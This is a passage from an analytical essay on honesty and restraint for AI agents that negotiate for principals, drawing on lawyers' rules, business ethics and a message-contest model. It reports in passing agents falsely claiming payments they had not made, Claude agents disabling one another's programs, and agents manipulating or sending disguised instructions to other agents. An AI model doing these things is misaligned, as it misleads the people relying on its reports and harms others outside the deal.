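An obvious starting point would be the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a "third person", meaning anyone except the client, including the other side. But Hope Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, notes that the rule permits "a degree of guile". Under the official comment, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch reproduces, an estimate of an item's value, or of what settlement a party would accept, ordinarily isn't a statement of material fact. Lawyers also generally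 have no duty to tell the other side facts that would help it, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's version. They may have to speak up if staying silent would assist a client's fraud.

The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* prohibits specific, verifiable false claims, such as a misstated cost figure. The table applies these rules to North's negotiations with the shopper. The columns for AI models are inferences from the developers' general honesty rules.

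| What North's representative does | A lawyer | OpenAI model, by default | OpenAI model with explicit instructions | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to give North's lowest price | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says North won't go below $33,000, when it would | Usually allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Says the car cost North $32,500, when it cost $29,000 | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed unless it breaks the law | Not allowed |

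So AI models start out under stricter rules than lawyers, who can bluff about their client's limit. But a client can't release a lawyer from the ban on false statements of fact, while OpenAI's customers can release its model from the default against misleading people. A shopper who knows she is dealing with a lawyer knows roughly which statements she can rely on, but she can't work this out for an OpenAI model because she can't see its instructions.

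Rule 4.1 also applies only to statements that the lawyer knows are false. That would excuse much of what went wrong among the simulated vending businesses, where agents often said they had made payments when they hadn't, but showed no sign of planning to lie. A rule for agents might need to require them to correct such a claim once it turns out to be wrong.

Rule 4.4 protects outsiders more directly, by forbidding means that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. An agent that flooded a rival with fake enquiries to keep it busy would break such a rule. But South's forty messages in an evening would be allowed, because their purpose is to sell a car. Most of the harm in the earlier cases is likewise a side effect of trying to win.

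### How far loyalty should go

In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr defended full loyalty within the law. He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks less of a player for bluffing, but hiding an ace up your sleeve is cheating. On this view, North's agent wrongs nobody by pretending it can't go below $33,000, because everyone knows sellers say such things.

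This argument works best between two experienced negotiators, who expect bluffs and discount them, and so gain little by bluffing. It works less well for a shopper who doesn't know that she is in a game, and it doesn't cover bystanders, who take no part in the negotiation. Carr's limit also protects people only as far as the law does. Two petrol stations whose software learns separately to keep prices high may be acting legally in most places, even though their customers pay more.

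Another argument for loyalty relies on a division of labour. A defence lawyer doesn't have to weigh the prosecution's case, because the prosecutor will present it and a judge or jury will decide. If each side has a competent advocate, the argument goes, the result is better than if each advocate tried to be fair. The theory of rival persuaders supports part of this, since a persuader who can expose a rival's omissions leaves the audience better informed.

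But the argument depends on the whole arrangement being in place, including well-matched advocates and someone to judge between them. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice, so having an advocate on each side isn't enough if one is much better. Nobody was judging the deals either. In the medical disputes, Dana had to wait while two loyal advocates argued over her bill.

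Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), argues that a wrong doesn't become permissible because a professional role gives it another name. Calling a lawyer's deception advocacy doesn't change what happened to the person deceived. For AI agents, this naturally suggests fixed limits on means, such as no lies, threats or sabotage, however much the principal would gain. An agent can follow such limits without predicting the consequences of a whole negotiation, and an auditor can check its messages afterwards. These limits would have stopped the Claude agents that disabled one another's programs in the fight over a server.

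Honest and peaceful methods can still do harm. South's forty messages might all be true and still do harm. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without communicating, and a hospital's software can raise premiums by recording complications that patients really had.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Joseph Heath argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition is supposed to push them towards lower prices and better products. He concludes that firms shouldn't profit from market failures, situations in which competition doesn't have this effect, even where the law allows it. His examples include pushing costs onto outsiders and exploiting customers' ignorance.

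This fits the cases here rather well. It allows North to undercut South, though South loses money, because competition is meant to work that way. An agent following it wouldn't spare a rival at customers' expense. It also counts against fabricated product claims, tacit price-fixing and messages that waste people's time.

Heath's principle gives less guidance when two agents are haggling over one surplus. Any price that both sides would accept is equally efficient, so the principle doesn't favour either of them. It also requires an agent to recognise market failures. Economists still disagree about how much cigarette advertising recruited smokers, so a sales agent can't be expected to settle such questions in the middle of a campaign.

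The remaining option is for the agent to weigh other people's welfare directly, counting a dollar of harm to a bystander as, say, ten cents or a full dollar of its principal's money. This can cover harms that no rule anticipated, and it distinguishes mild annoyance from serious injury. But someone has to choose the weight, and it matters a great deal whose welfare the agent counts.

### People with an agent and people without one

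Suppose the shopper's assistant gave North's profit the same weight as the shopper's savings. Moving the price from $34,000 to $32,000 would save her $2,000 and cost North $2,000, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer the lower price, and she would gain nothing by having it negotiate for her. The outcome wouldn't necessarily be fairer either, because North's agent could take almost the whole surplus.

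A counterparty with its own capable agent doesn't need this kind of help. It needs the other agent to be honest, so that its own agent has accurate facts. It also needs the other agent not to hack or trick its own. It can look after the price itself and walk away from bad terms. This is roughly the position in Claude's constitution, and it seems right for two well-matched sides.

The same reasoning gives less support to hard bargaining against someone who has no agent, or a much weaker one. Under Rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer must not pretend to be disinterested, and must correct any misunderstanding about the lawyer's role. A sales agent could likewise tell the shopper plainly that it works for North, and refuse to exploit an obvious mistake, such as an offer above the advertised price, which some simulated buyers made.

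Third parties need more than honesty between the agents, because they can't refuse the deal. If a tenant runs a noisy workshop at night, the neighbours don't benefit from the landlord's agent and the tenant's agent being honest with each other. The same is true of people whose time a sales campaign wastes and patients who wait while two companies exchange appeals. The case for at least one agent considering these people is much stronger if no one else will.

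An agent can give considerable weight to bystanders' welfare and none to the profit of a rival for the same customers. If North's agent gave South's profit a weight *r*, each dollar of sales it took from South would be worth only 1 − *r* dollars to it, so it would act as though the prize were (1 − *r*)*V* instead of *V*. At *r* = 1, it would have no reason to compete, and in a pricing contest North's customers would lose the benefit of a lower price.

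### What restraint costs

The standard contest model, in which each side's share equals its share of the effort, can show what happens when an agent gives weight to bystanders. Let each message cost *c* to send and do *h* dollars of harm to people outside the contest. North's agent gives that harm a weight *w*, so it chooses its number of messages *x*₁ to maximise

$$V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2} - (c+wh)\,x_1 .$$

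It acts as if each message cost *c* + *wh*, although North still pays only *c*. Setting the gain from one more message equal to its apparent cost gives one condition for each side:

$$V\,\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=c+wh, \qquad V\,\frac{x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=c .$$

The second condition is for South, whose agent ignores the harm. Suppose the prize is again $900,000 and each message still costs $1 but now does $1 of harm, ten times as much as in the earlier example. If North's agent counts that harm in full (*w* = 1), it treats each message as costing $2. Dividing one condition by the other shows that South sends twice as many messages as North. Substituting this ratio into either condition gives 100,000 messages from North and 200,000 from South.

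| Restraint | Messages (North / South) | Net (North / South) | Harm to third parties | Dealers' profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225,000 / 225,000 | $225,000 / $225,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
| North only, *w* = 0.1 | 204,000 / 224,000 | $224,500 / $246,900 | $428,600 | $42,900 |
| North only, *w* = 1 | 100,000 / 200,000 | $200,000 / $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Both, *w* = 1 | 112,500 / 112,500 | $337,500 / $337,500 | $225,000 | $450,000 |

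When North alone counts the harm in full, it gives up $25,000 and third parties avoid $150,000 of harm. South gains the most, $175,000, without showing any consideration for third parties. That will seem unfair to North, even though the result is better overall. South also sends fewer messages, because it is now well ahead and gains less from each extra one.

The second row may be the most useful. If North gives third parties' losses a weight of only a tenth, it loses about $500 and spares them about $21,400 of harm. North loses so little because it was already sending messages until the last one barely paid for itself. Skipping the last few costs it almost nothing, and South has little reason to respond. Even the weak preference for kindness that OpenAI tells its models to assume could therefore justify some restraint, at least if the principal hasn't ruled it out.

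Two dealers who both show restraint each make $112,500 more than if neither did, because they waste less on cancelling out each other's messages. But if messages do people good, *h* is negative and the same agent would send more of them. An agent selling cheap glasses in a town where nobody knows the prices should probably advertise more than profit alone would justify.

All these figures are for a contest in which the prize is fixed and restraint affects only the number of messages. They don't apply to a pricing contest, where holding back means keeping prices high.

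### Foresight, consent and the temptation to switch

An agent often can't tell how a deal will affect people outside it. In the book swap, Claude often misjudged which of two books its own principal would prefer, even after interviewing that person. An agent will usually know much less about a neighbour or the next customer. The same model might also misjudge the same harm in millions of deals.

Ignoring the harm is also a guess, though, since it treats *h* as zero. For some harms, that guess is plainly worse than a rough estimate. An agent doesn't need to know anything about a particular shopper to predict that a fortieth message will probably annoy her. It has much less basis for predicting that a tobacco company's marketing plan will increase smoking, or that a low price will eventually bankrupt a competitor. A sensible agent would give weight to direct, predictable effects and leave the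 remote ones to regulators, who can collect evidence over many cases.

A principal might also object that it never asked its agent to consider outsiders. If North pays for a sales agent that gives up $25,000 to spare strangers' attention without telling North, North has a fair complaint. OpenAI wants models to agree with users in advance on how much they may spend and what side effects are acceptable, and not to pursue goals covertly without consent. Secretly weighing outsiders' welfare would be hard to reconcile with that.

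The signed document that Anthropic reportedly considered could solve much of this. It might require the agent to stop contacting anyone who hasn't replied after three attempts, and to pass up a gain when a bystander would clearly lose several times as much. The principal could then accept those terms or use something else. Lawyers' clients are in a similar position, since they must accept that their lawyer can't make false statements to the other side.

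The principal's consent also matters more in some cases than in others. An agent needs permission to give away its principal's money, for example by accepting a second-choice book so that a colleague can have the first, but it doesn't need permission to refuse to defraud someone, because the principal never had a right to the proceeds. Sending legal but annoying messages falls between the two, and there it seems enough for the agent to tell its principal what it won't do. The bystanders haven't consented either, and nobody will ask them to.

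Competition may push even a principal who knows and approves of the limits to drop them. If South's agent is restrained, North makes $337,500 with a restrained agent and $400,000 with a ruthless one. If South's agent is ruthless, those figures fall to $200,000 and $225,000. North therefore does better with the ruthless agent whatever South does. South can make the same calculation, so both choose ruthless agents and make $225,000 each instead of $337,500. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which one dealer's good intentions can't solve.

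In practice, a principal may gain fairly little from having a ruthless agent. In the book swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and half to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results by six times as much. On those figures, a considerate Opus agent would have done better for its principal than a ruthless Haiku agent. But colleagues swapping books have little at stake, and ruthlessness could bring much larger gains where agents can make money by misleading customers.

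A developer with a better model could restrain its agent and still earn customers more than they would make with a ruthless agent built on a weaker model. Suppose North's agent needs only 50 cents for a message that costs South $1, but its restraint makes it treat each message as costing 50 cents more. The two dealers then send 225,000 messages each, and North makes $337,500. It would make $225,000 with a ruthless agent no better than South's, and $400,000 if the better agent were ruthless too. The restrained agent therefore keeps its advantage only until another developer offers an equally good model without the restraint.

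### Who could make restraint common

Escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires changing both sides' behaviour at once, as the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising did. A law could similarly limit how often sales agents may contact people, or ban disguised instructions to other agents. Such a law would bind companies that download a model and run it themselves, which no developer's rule can do.

In April 2026, Anthropic observed that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf didn't yet exist, according to both accounts of the *Financial Times* report. In its book-swap study, Anthropic looked to the rules for human representatives. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood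 its client. These measures would be useful, but they mainly protect the client, so the certification exam would still need requirements that cover people outside the deal.

A platform that hosts the contest could act faster, because it controls what agents can do there. It could cap each dealer at 112,500 messages, which would give the same result as if both dealers held back. Or it could charge $1 a message, which would also bring each dealer down to 112,500 messages. Each dealer would then spend $112,500 on sending messages and another $112,500 on the fee, and net $225,000, the same as before. Bystanders would do equally well in both cases, but the dealers would keep the savings under the cap, while the platform would get them under the fee. A platform that earns money from every message may also be slow to discourage messages by other means.

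If one developer's model represents both sides of a deal, the developer could make both agents give the same weight to outsiders' welfare, so neither principal would lose out to a rival whose agent ignored outsiders. This is already possible within one market, since Claude represented everyone in Anthropic's two office experiments. The "negotiation norms" that Anthropic is reportedly studying could similarly let agents be honest without putting their principals at a disadvantage, if each agent could rely on the other to follow them.

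There are good reasons to be wary of this arrangement. A law firm usually can't represent both sides of a deal unless both agree, because it might favour one of them. A developer might likewise favour the customer who pays for the more expensive model. A developer that teaches rivals' agents to send fewer messages also has to make sure they don't learn to avoid cutting prices. Even an agreement between rivals to advertise less can break competition law, which makes sense given that eyeglasses cost more in US states that restricted advertising.

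If the two dealers use models from different developers, the developers face the same dilemma, since each may worry that its customers will leave for a company with fewer scruples. Developers could announce common limits and publish tests of whether their models keep to them, and platforms could admit only agents that pass. Limits on the methods agents use, such as a ban on lying, would be the easiest to agree on, because outsiders can more easily check whether an agent lied than whether it gave bystanders the right weight.

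### An agent that nobody uses

Companies can also influence a regulator's choice of rules for such contests just by making a new agent available. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart studied this in *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (2026), using a dataset of over 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in bargaining, trading and persuasion games.

In their model, a regulator first chooses the rules of a market, such as whether the two sides can exchange messages, whether there is a deadline and what each side knows about the other. The two sides, Alice and Bob, then each choose a language model to represent them. The researchers find the pairs of choices from which neither side would want to switch, and the regulator picks the rules that make the resulting payoffs most equal.

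In the main example, Alice and Bob can choose among four models. The regulator picks a set of rules that gives Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model that both can use. Under the existing rules, she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but its release has raised Alice's result from 0.49 to 0.52 and lowered Bob's from 0.50 to 0.46.

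Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 of these situations. In about a third of the cases where a new model helped one side and hurt the other, neither side ended up using it. That share measures how often there is an opportunity to manipulate the regulator. The researchers added the new models themselves, so nobody in the simulation was trying to do this. A real company would need to predict the regulator's response quite accurately to do it on purpose.

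Adding a model often improved the outcome when the regulator wanted the largest total gain, but often backfired when it wanted an equal division. When the regulator didn't change the rules in response to a new model, its chosen measure got worse in roughly 40% of cases.

This matters for restraint because a ruthless agent could shape the rules before anyone deploys it. Suppose a regulator lets agents negotiate in free conversation, and a company then releases one that is very good at manipulating people. The regulator might then restrict everyone to numerical offers. In Liang and Xu's experiment with GPT-5-mini, that restriction moved about nine points of the surplus from sellers to buyers. If the company represents buyers, it might welcome the new rule and never use its manipulative agent again.

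The regulator in the simulation has no good response because it can change the market's rules but can't restrict which models people use. If it could keep Alice's new model out, the original rules would again give her 0.49 and Bob 0.50. A real regulator could do this by requiring agents to be certified, if it could tell in advance which ones to refuse.
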